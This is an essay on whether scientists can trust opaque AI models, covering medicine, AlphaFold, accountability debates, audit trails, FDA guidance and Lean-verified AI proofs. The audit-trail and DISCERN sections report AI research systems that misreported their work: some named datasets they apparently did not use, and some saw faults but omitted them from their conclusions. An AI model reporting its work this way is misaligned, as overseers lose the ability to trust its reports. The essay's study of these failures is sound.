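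London's more striking examples are of explanations that led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Another plausible theory, which also failed, led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by bone marrow transplants. In each case patients would have been better off if doctors had relied less on the explanation and more on testing.

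He contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough that their explanations are a good guide to whether it will stand. In much of medicine, knowledge of causes is patchy, so he thinks that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand how it works will harm some patients. He would still restrict each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on several sets of data, look for circumstances in which its accuracy drops, compare it with what doctors already do, and keep checking it after hospitals began to use it.

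London's examples show that a convincing explanation can be wrong. They are weaker evidence that scientists can do without a correct one, since doctors came to trust aspirin and lithium over decades of use and a new model has no such history. His argument works best for a system that reads thousands of scans a month, because people can find and count its mistakes. A research group that uses a model once, to support one new claim, has very few results to check for mistakes.

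### Grounds for calling a system reliable

Philosophers have tried to say what else could justify trust in a process that nobody can follow. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed *computational reliabilism*, which they first applied to computer simulations. It builds on Alvin Goldman's proposal that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are correct most of the time, even if nobody has surveyed every step of the calculation.

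Goldman's theory does not ask people to show that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek do ask this of scientists, who routinely have to defend their methods to each other. They describe four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Researchers verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing the results with measurements.
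- Robustness analysis. They build models with different structures and see whether they agree, in case one model's simplifications produced the result.
- A history of successes and failures with the same methods.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because one expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic.

Evidence that a method is reliable must itself come from reliable methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. Scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary instruments, so the objection is hardly specific to computers.

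*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, but the theory fits a trained network less well than a simulation. Programmers can verify an airflow simulation against the equations it is supposed to solve. The antibiotic network's programmers could look for bugs in the training code, but they had no correct formula to compare with the one the network learned. Halicin would also have done badly on robustness, since its rank varied widely across the comparison models.

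That leaves validation and past performance as the main evidence for a network, and Duede doubts that they are enough. He notes that accuracy on held-out data gives some support to a network's outputs, but argues that scientists in most fields require more before they accept a claim. In his view, no established theory yet explains how we could have stronger grounds for considering a network reliable without examining its internal logic. Computational reliabilism is an attempt at such a theory and a good one for simulations, but for networks it relies largely on the kind of evidence that Duede considers insufficient.

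### Accurate answers to a different question

Even a very accurate model may predict something other than what its users want to know. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a related problem *link uncertainty*. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that scientists trying to understand a phenomenon through a model often lack evidence connecting the two, and that the model's complexity is not the main obstacle.

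A pneumonia model that London discusses shows the danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The rating was correct for the hospitals in the data because doctors there usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

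London replies that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who dies under existing care. He argues that hospitals should have validated it for the decision they wanted to make, and that a good test of that decision would have exposed the problem. Sullivan's argument partly supports him, because researchers can gather the missing evidence from outside the model. But they have to know which test to run. A doctor who can see that a model lowers its predicted risk for patients with asthma will be suspicious at once, while someone who sees only the model's accuracy may never think to check those patients separately. This is a strong practical reason to want an explanation even from a model that has passed its tests.

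### Outside the tested range

Even when a model answers the right question, people may apply it to cases too different from those they tested it on. In the assay example, suppose the chemist applies the model to a new kind of molecule and the share of its picks that are active falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. One positive assay result now means a 27 per cent chance that the compound is active, rather than 82 per cent. Two positive results mean an 87 per cent chance. If she doesn't know that the model has become less accurate, she will be far too confident in a single positive result.

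London's rule, that people should use a system only for tasks on which they have tested it, would prevent this mistake. Scientists find this hard to follow because they often use these models to find something unfamiliar. Researchers who want a new class of antibiotic, for example, are looking for molecules unlike those in the training data.

Researchers can still extend the tested range as they work. If the chemist runs the assay on 100 of the new molecules that the model picks, she should expect about 22 positives if its hit rate is still 20 per cent, and about seven if it has dropped to 2 per cent. That difference is enough to warn her before she spends years on one compound. This approach requires a supply of new cases whose answers researchers can check fairly soon, which chemists often have and earthquake scientists do not. When checks are slow, an explanation could help by showing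 whether the model relies on something that still applies. But the explanation would need to be correct, and London's examples show that people readily accept incorrect ones.

### When the prediction is the evidence

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for Duede's argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Scientists traditionally find the shape through slow, expensive experiments, such as scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophical paper on AlphaFold, reports that the main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, most of them determined by experiment. By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million.

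Most scientists who use these structures do not check them first. A drug company may take a predicted structure, use other software to design molecules that fit it, and test in the laboratory whether the most promising ones work, without ever measuring the protein's shape. Duede gives protein structure prediction as an example of treating a network's outputs as findings, so his defence of opaque models does not cover this use.

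*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that science already knows.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

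No individual knows a general principle that determines how proteins fold. If AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge, and such knowledge requires a known principle, then AlphaFold must contain a principle that science knows although no scientist does. The paper accepts this surprising conclusion. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as an institution can know things that no individual knows, provided they take the form of claims, the institution filters them for truth, and other research can use them.

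This solution assumes that AlphaFold has learned something like a principle of folding, but the paper grants that it may instead rely on shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature. The second claim seems easier to give up. The paper defends it by comparing a reliable prediction to a lottery ticket. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that hers will lose. But every lottery ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein's sequence. In that respect AlphaFold is more like a thermometer, and people can learn the temperature from a good thermometer without knowing how it works.

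The comparison with a thermometer has limits, because people understand how thermometers work and used that knowledge to build them. AlphaFold's designers built some biology into the system, but they had no theory of folding to include. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* also argues that computational reliabilism cannot account for AlphaFold, since researchers cannot validate a prediction for a protein whose structure is unknown. But this objection would apply to every instrument, since no one can validate an instrument on the very measurement they need it for. They test it instead on cases where they know the answer, and biologists can do the same with proteins whose structures they measure after AlphaFold has made its prediction. They still cannot be sure that an unmeasured protein resembles the ones they checked, which is the problem of the tested range again.

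How much an error in a predicted structure matters depends on how the structure is used. If a drug company designs a molecule from a predicted structure and shows that the molecule works, it has tested what it most needs to know, and a small mistake in the structure may do no harm. If the molecule fails, the company may not be able to tell whether the structure or the design was to blame. A biologist who publishes a claim about what a protein does, with the predicted structure as the only evidence, has no later experiment to catch a mistake. Her readers are relying entirely on AlphaFold's record with other proteins, so she has the best reason to measure the structure before publishing.

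## The view that people and records must answer for results

A biologist who relies on AlphaFold's track record also relies on the people who compiled it. If a claim she bases on it is wrong, her readers will want to know who tested the system, on which proteins, and what they left out. Some writers on opaque AI think these questions matter more than how the model works, because science has always worked without direct access to scientists' thoughts. An editor who suspects that a chemist invented a result asks for the laboratory notebook and the raw data. An ethics committee approves a trial under a named investigator, who must answer for any harm to participants. On this view, researchers can use an opaque model as long as someone is answerable for the result and keeps a record that outsiders can inspect.

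That assumes a person can answer for a system that nobody understands. Philosophers have argued about this since 2023.

### Trust and reliance

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the observation that research teams often combine evidence from several specialities, and no member could check all of it. Many philosophers conclude that such work requires scientists to trust each other, which Koskinen calls the *necessary trust view*. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, she distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed, as when a climber's rope breaks. Scientists trust their colleagues to follow accepted procedures, report honestly, and make acceptable choices when values are involved. They also expect each other to document their work so that another expert can check it later.

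Scientific instruments used to fit this view. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the engineers who do. Koskinen argues that scientists can't rely on AI developers in the same way, because a trained network is essentially opaque, in Humphreys' sense, even to them. Nobody can therefore take "full, informed responsibility" for how the network sorts images or patients into groups.

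Her example is a small printed patch of swirling colours that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to confuse image classifiers. When the patch appears in a photograph, the classifiers label the photograph as a toaster, whatever else is in it. It is not entirely clear why. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake, and no one can tell her what to look for.

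Like Duede, Koskinen does not object to opaque models that only suggest ideas, but she worries about models whose output serves as evidence. She also considers whether a scientist and her AI tool might together count as one "extended" agent who can be trusted. She doubts it, because a scientist who uses an opaque model can't stop and explain the process to her colleagues, or find someone who can, as she could with an ordinary instrument.

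### Replies to Koskinen

Jakob Ortmann answers her in *Of opaque oracles* with the example of AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of the protein system. He argues that scientists who depend on an opaque system need it to be reliable and need trustworthy people to have tested it properly for the use in question, but they do not need to trust anyone who understands it. AlphaFold2's developers had it tested this way by entering it in a contest where independent assessors compared its predictions with measured structures the entrants had not seen.

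Ortmann's answer keeps more of the necessary trust view than it may seem to, because scientists still have to trust people. They now trust the testers, who can be fully informed about a test even if they know nothing about the network's internal workings. This works well for proteins, where laboratories keep measuring new structures. It helps less with the value choices that concern Koskinen, because even after a test shows how often a classifier is wrong, somebody has to decide which mistakes are acceptable.

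Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University, replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024) that "taking responsibility" can mean either fully understanding how a system works inside or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Peters thinks Koskinen assumes the stronger meaning. He considers that meaning untenable and offers two examples against it.

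Parents often cannot explain why their three-year-old acts as he does, yet they are usually liable for the damage he causes. This shows that people can bear moral and legal responsibility for something they don't understand. The example is less useful for science, because parents who would pay for a broken window cannot vouch for their son's account of how it broke. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a May 2024 reply, which Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty*. She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque tools, but argues that they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility, which means being able to stand behind the output as evidence.

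The other example is the scientist herself, who is not fully aware of her own assumptions and mental processes. If responsibility required full understanding, no researcher could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept private thoughts as evidence and instead requires a public justification, which others can examine regardless of what went on in the researcher's head. Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques she saw and mention her training and past accuracy, but she cannot prove that the plaques led to her diagnosis. Her colleagues accept this justification, and Peters argues that a developer can offer much the same for an opaque model, including results from methods that highlight the features it used.

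Peters has the stronger argument where science already relies on expert judgment that nobody can fully spell out. Researchers check such judgments by having two people score the same scans separately, hiding which patients had the treatment, and measuring how often the scorers agree. They can check a model in the same ways. But scientists have had longer to learn how people go wrong than how models do, and have built their checks around human errors. For example, no one expected the toaster patch until somebody went looking for weaknesses.

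### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a neural network does not belong to any familiar category, which would make the dispute harder to settle. He examines why scientists are entitled to believe that different kinds of sources are reliable, and finds that none of the usual reasons applies to deep learning.

Some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron in a tube of gas, which frees more electrons, until there is enough charge to measure. This happens every time, as long as the conditions are right. Users don't need to know the theory. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone could properly explain how lenses bend light. A neural network also runs on physical hardware, but its output depends on the function it has learned,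 and no physical process links the protein or earthquake being studied to the number the network produces.

Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. Someone who knows the theory can say why the procedure works and when it will fail, even if the calculation is too long to check by hand. A network's programmers don't know what principles, if any, its parameters express.

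Experts are different again, because they are reliable only if they have good reasons. Duede imagines a physicist who accepts a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and reviewers have checked the proof. She cannot follow the proof herself, but she is confident in the theorem because somebody can. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could inspect them, so anyone who trusted the network would be relying on evidence that nobody had seen.

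That leaves the network's past accuracy, which Duede considers insufficient alone, partly because training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. A test set may also contain too few rare events to show how a model handles them. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but thinks philosophers need a new account of why. Žliobaitė (2025) is less inclined to set these models apart and treats them as *learned measurement instruments*, while granting that they challenge older ideas about measurement and responsibility.

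For anyone who has to answer for a model, the implications of Duede's comparison matter more than the choice of label. The maker of a Geiger counter can use physics and a few tests to state the conditions under which it works. A model's developer has to discover those conditions almost entirely by testing, and they may change when the model is retrained. If nobody writes them down, the next user has no way to know them.

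### The contents of an audit trail

An *audit trail* is the stored record of the data, code, prompts, runs and decisions behind a result. A study that uses one network for one prediction needs a fairly short audit trail. An AI scientist system needs a much longer one because it makes many choices that a person would otherwise have made and might remember. The table lists what a full audit trail would contain. The "fingerprint" in the first row is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

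| Item | What it contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The exact files, their origin, a fingerprint of each, and every exclusion | Whether the system analysed the dataset named in the paper, and whether it dropped awkward cases |
| Code | Every script the system ran, with software versions | Whether the calculation matches the described method and gives the same numbers again |
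| Model | The name, version and settings of each model | Whether a fault later found in that version could affect the result |
| Instructions | What people asked for, and the standing instructions in the software | How much of the idea came from people, and whether someone asked for a particular answer |
| Runs | The time and result of every run, including failures | Whether the paper reports one lucky result out of many |
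| Tool calls | Each search, database query or laboratory command, and what came back | Whether the system opened the papers it cites, and whether an experiment took place |
| Choices | The hypotheses the system considered, kept and dropped, in order | Whether the paper presents a guess made after the results as a prediction |
| Tests | The test plan, the pass mark set in advance, the results and the tester's name | Whether the evidence covers the use that people made of the result |
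| Human decisions | Who approved, changed or overruled each step, and when | Who must answer for it, and whether they had time to look |

The list of runs is easy to overlook and can change the meaning of a result completely. Suppose a system looks for a link between a gene and a disease in data that contain none. It tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one comes out positive is

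1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the paper describes only the successful analysis, its finding appears to have had a one-in-20 chance of being a fluke. A reader who sees all 20 runs knows that at least one fluke was more likely than not.

The record is much more useful if software separate from the research system writes it. In the noise experiment that Undark described, the research systems' final reports named a dataset that the systems sometimes seem not to have used, so a record built from their own summaries would have repeated the mistake. A model's written account of why it chose a hypothesis also belongs in the record, but only as something the model wrote. Rerunning the work is a weaker check than it is for ordinary software. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its maker may withdraw it, so the stored outputs may be the only evidence of what happened.

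### A hundred papers at once

A complete record does no good if nobody has time to read it. FARS, an AI scientist system that started work on 12 February 2026, ran for more than 417 hours and wrote over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes software built to help people decide which of these papers to read. The software turns the papers, their review scores and the reviewers' comments into maps and charts of topics, quality and common faults.

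Pal and Mueller tried it on the first 103 papers. An automated reviewing service, PaperReview.ai, had scored 75.7 per cent of them between 5 and 6, a range labelled acceptable, and very few higher. They used a language model to extract the criticisms from the written reviews, then checked and grouped them by hand. Papers that scored below 5 were more likely to draw complaints about weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work, thin statistical testing, and too little checking of whether the results depended on particular settings. Pal and Mueller suggest that rigour, more than novelty, separates the better papers from the worse.

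That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the same automated service produced both the scores and the complaints, so the pattern may partly reflect what PaperReview.ai penalises. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have often taken signs of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they don't suit, and that AI tools for evaluating science are especially prone to this misuse. A score that helps someone choose which paper to read first could easily become a reason to believe the paper. Pal and Mueller say their software does not validate scientific claims or replace expert review. It also works from finished papers and reviews, so it cannot show whether a system ran the analysis its paper describes.

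### What the working record adds

In September 2026, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues published *DISCERN*, a benchmark that examines the work behind a language model's report. They gave eight models 203 tasks in the life sciences, using real public datasets. Each model worked in a sealed environment with no internet access, while separate software recorded the code it ran, its tool calls, its final report and the amount of text it processed.

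In 79 tasks, the model had to prepare data that might contain a planted fault, such as genetic positions taken from mismatched versions of the genome. In another 102, it had to carry out an analysis that might have a hidden trap. One of these used a standard program to find regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad regions, but the program's default setting suits narrow ones. With that setting, the program runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete but is too small. In the last 22 tasks, the model had to propose a hypothesis based on a file of evidence, and three other AI models then criticised the hypothesis. Some tasks contained no fault, and models lost marks for rejecting sound data.

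The models received perfect scores in 60.8 per cent of the data evaluations, 34.2 per cent of the analysis evaluations and 0.6 per cent of the hypothesis evaluations. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 78.1 out of 100. A model could do useful work without a perfect score.

Models sometimes recognised a problem but left it out of their conclusions, which is the more important result for anyone designing an audit trail. A reviewer who reads only the conclusion would not know that the model had seen the problem. The record also showed that GPT-4.1, an older model, ran no code in 20 of its 181 data and analysis tasks. The amount of text processed was a poor indicator of quality. Claude Opus 5 processed three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored almost the same.

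Huang and colleagues planted the faults themselves and knew what a correct answer looked like. A journal or regulator with the same record would have to spot the unsuitable default setting without that knowledge. The benchmark therefore shows that a record can contain the evidence of a mistake, but it does not measure how often a busy reader would find it.

### A drug regulator's test of credibility

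Checking everything in such a record would be wasteful for a minor use of AI and might still not be enough for a dangerous one. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance meant to match the amount of checking to the risk. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used only to discover drugs, so it would not cover the network that found halicin. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind companies. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which also call for a clearly defined use and for checks in proportion to risk.

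The draft has seven steps. In an invented case that shows how they fit together, a company is testing a pill that may reduce liver scarring and wants to use an opaque network to judge the scarring from images of tissue samples.

1. **Define the question.** Did scarring improve in more patients who took the pill than in patients who took a placebo?
2. **Define the context of use.** The network will grade samples from adults in this trial, prepared in named laboratories, at the start and after a year. The company also has to say whether doctors will grade them.
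3. **Assess the risk.** The FDA combines *model influence*, how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence, with *decision consequence*, how much harm a wrong decision could do. If the network alone decides who improved, its influence is high. If two pathologists grade every sample and the network only prompts them to look again, its influence is low. The consequence is serious in both cases, since patients might take a useless drug for years.
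4. **Plan the evidence.** The company describes the network, its training data and the tests it must pass. A riskier use calls for stricter tests.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Report the results,** including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.** If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model or give up the proposed use.

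The plan in step 4 needs care. Suppose the pill does nothing, and 20 per cent of patients improve in each group. The network correctly recognises 85 per cent of the patients who improved and 90 per cent of those who did not. In the placebo group, it will report that 25 per cent improved:

0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.25.

Now suppose the pill changes the colour of the tissue slightly, so that the network correctly recognises only 80 per cent of treated patients who did not improve. In the treated group it will report

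0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.33.

The useless pill appears to help an extra 8 per cent of patients. The network is still 85 per cent accurate across both groups, so it might pass a check that measured only overall accuracy. A better plan would have pathologists grade a sample of images from each group without knowing which patients took the pill. Among 200 patients in each group who did not improve, they should find that the network wrongly reported improvement in about 20 on placebo and 40 on the pill. That gap is too large to put down to chance in most trials, and nobody needs to know how the network works to find it.

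Someone has to suspect that the pill might change how tissue looks, or at least insist on testing the two groups separately. The FDA's steps require a company to write down what it tested and why, so a reviewer may notice a missing comparison, but they don't guarantee that anyone will.

### Signing for what nobody can check

Critics can object that if nobody can tell whether an output is right, having a person sign for it gives the institution someone to blame but gives readers no more reason to believe the result. Under Koskinen's distinction between legal and informed responsibility, the signer would have only the legal kind. The problem is worse when papers are produced quickly. One person who signed every FARS paper would have had about two and a half hours for each, working day and night for more than two weeks.

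Peters worries more about what happens if nobody has to sign. Developers choose the training data, the tests and the limits on a system's use, and he argues that excusing them because the system is opaque would make them careless about these choices. In his second reply, he adds that trust and responsibility come in degrees. Scientists are never certain of their conclusions, and developers who have used accepted methods to reduce the uncertainty about a model can take responsibility for it, even if some uncertainty remains.

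This is a good reason to hold developers responsible, but the objection still applies to any signature that claims too much, so it helps to specify what each person signs for. In the liver trial, a pathologist can sign for the grades she gave without knowing who took the pill, and a statistician can sign for the comparison between her grades and the network's. The company's chief scientist can sign that the test plan came before the results and that the report includes every run. Each of them can know that their statement is true, and nobody has to sign for the network's reasons. Each needs enough time to check the statement and the authority to refuse to sign it.

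The same division of labour helps less with a paper whose single claim comes from an AI scientist system and can't be tested for years. The owner can truthfully sign for the data, the code and the list of runs. Readers then know whom to ask and can look for mistakes, but if the claim rests on the model's own judgment, they have little more reason to believe it than before.

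## Machine-checked proofs that people cannot follow

An AI system's claim about a drug or an alloy may take years to test, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable programming language. The check works regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. Mathematics is therefore a good place to find out whether a check can replace an explanation, and a proof that OpenAI released in September 2026 is an unusually hard case.

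### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

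On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, spent another 17 hours writing and verifying the Lean version.

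In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid moving, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches. Its speed grows without limit, although its energy stays finite. The official problem allows such a force, but the proof doesn't settle the case without one.

Mathematicians already knew something about the strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the work relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved fluid motion into a flow that breaks down. The outside force they used was not smooth enough to satisfy the prize rules, but the agents appear to have found a way to make it smooth.

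How the agents reached the result is much less clear. OpenAI's staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between them. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

### What mathematicians made of it

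Mathematicians soon came to think the proof was correct, but they could learn little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that because the Lean code compiled as expected, the community seems to agree that the proof is correct. But he says the paper "is not written for humans", because it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas connect. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

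James Maynard of Oxford, who signed the Fields medallists' declaration, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper "terribly written". He is not a neutral reader, because he was working on the same problem and is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he was just as frank about his own rushed, AI-assisted papers, one of which he described as "AI slop", according to Quanta.

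Formal acceptance will take much longer. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. In late November, Hindustan Times still listed the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem.

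### How Lean checks a proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a small theorem that also helps to show how Lean works. If p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. One way to prove it in Lean is:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
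  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first line states the theorem. The second factorises the cubic, and the command `ring` proves that the two sides are equal by ordinary algebra. The third puts the factorised form into the goal. The last combines three facts: a square is never negative, x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, and the product of two non-negative numbers is not negative.

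Each command produces a chain of elementary steps. A fairly small program called the kernel checks every step against the fixed rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The kernel therefore rejects a false proof even if the commands, or the AI system that wrote them, made a mistake. If someone typed the wrong factorisation in the second line, `ring` would fail and Lean would report an error there. Code that passes without errors is said to compile.

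Until recently, formalising proofs was too slow for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that a person needed about 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a research page takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would need 132,800 hours of human work. Cook compares that with the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra took. The comparison is loose, because it matches a person's working hours against elapsed time on an unknown number of machines, but it shows why mathematicians are only now receiving long, difficult proofs that a computer has already checked.

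### What people still have to trust

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes result depends on definitions of a smooth force, finite energy and a solution to the equations. If a definition accidentally allowed a rougher force, the code could compile and the proof would be valid, but it would not solve the prize problem, for the same reason that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work did not.

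Bastounis and colleagues describe mistakes like this in a project in which Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. The project counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books as formalised. Jack McCarthy looked through those statements and said that none was accurate. The code compiled, but it did not express the mathematics in the book.

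Readers must also know what assumptions the code relies on. A programmer can write the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add a new axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Either could make a worthless proof look complete. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, rests on three standard axioms, and that one command lists every axiom a theorem uses. This makes any extra axiom easy to spot.

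Finally, the kernel might contain a bug. Mathematicians took particular care over this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Two checkers that other people wrote independently of Lean's kernel also accepted the whole proof, one of them in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is slightly awkward because Claude helped to find the proof.

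According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Two of the proof checkers come with formal proofs, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result one day after Alpöge released it.

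Alpöge says he is presenting a complete argument before mastering the large area of mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he had not released by late November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a guide to the methods, and that the Clay institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November.

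If the formal statement is right, these checks give mathematicians excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody has read the whole proof. Durán and Formanek's account of reliability fits a proof checker much better than a neural network, because a checker has to follow known rules and programmers can test whether it does. The check has replaced an explanation as evidence that the theorem is true, but mathematicians cannot learn from it which ideas made the proof work.

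### When the code and the paper contain different proofs

Many readers also assume that the Lean code shows the accompanying paper to be correct. Bastounis and colleagues dispute this, and their small theorem about the cubic shows why. They wrote a faulty proof of it, which factorises the cubic as

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and then says that both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, this formula gives −1, but p(0) is 1. They gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the faulty proof had passed.

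An AI system that translates proofs can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument, so the system can repair a mistake or replace a sound argument with a different one and still succeed. A successful translation can therefore establish that the theorem is true without showing that the written proof is right.

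Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this sort in the Navier–Stokes release. One concerns Lemma 8.6, a supporting result about a function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join. An operator N measures how F changes in the direction v = (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma concerns the reverse operation, N⁻¹, and limits how large N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives can be. The paper gives the limit as

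‖N⁻¹F‖ up to m derivatives ≤ Cₘ × ‖F‖ up to m + 4 derivatives,

where ‖·‖ means the largest value that the function or any of those derivatives takes, and Cₘ is a constant that does not depend on F. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of F. It is therefore weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative to reach the same conclusion.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with frequencies k = (k₁, k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers. Applying N⁻¹ divides each wave by a multiple of v · k, which can be as small as roughly 1/|k|, so the wave can grow by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has r derivatives of limited size, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻ʳ. The total is therefore at most a multiple of the sum of |k|ᵐ⁺¹⁻ʳ over all nonzero frequencies.

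With r = m + 4, each term is |k|⁻³. The number of frequencies of size about n is proportional to n, so the sum behaves like

Σ n × n⁻³ = Σ n⁻²,

which is finite. With r = m + 5 it behaves like Σ n⁻³, which is also finite. With only m + 3 derivatives it would behave like Σ n⁻¹, which grows without limit, and this argument would fail.

By this calculation, the paper's four extra derivatives are enough, so the mismatch does not suggest that the lemma is false, but the Lean result does not verify the paper's stronger version. The final theorem probably doesn't need that version, since the Lean code proves the theorem with weaker estimates. But a mathematician who wanted to use Lemma 8.6 in other work would have to check the paper's proof herself.

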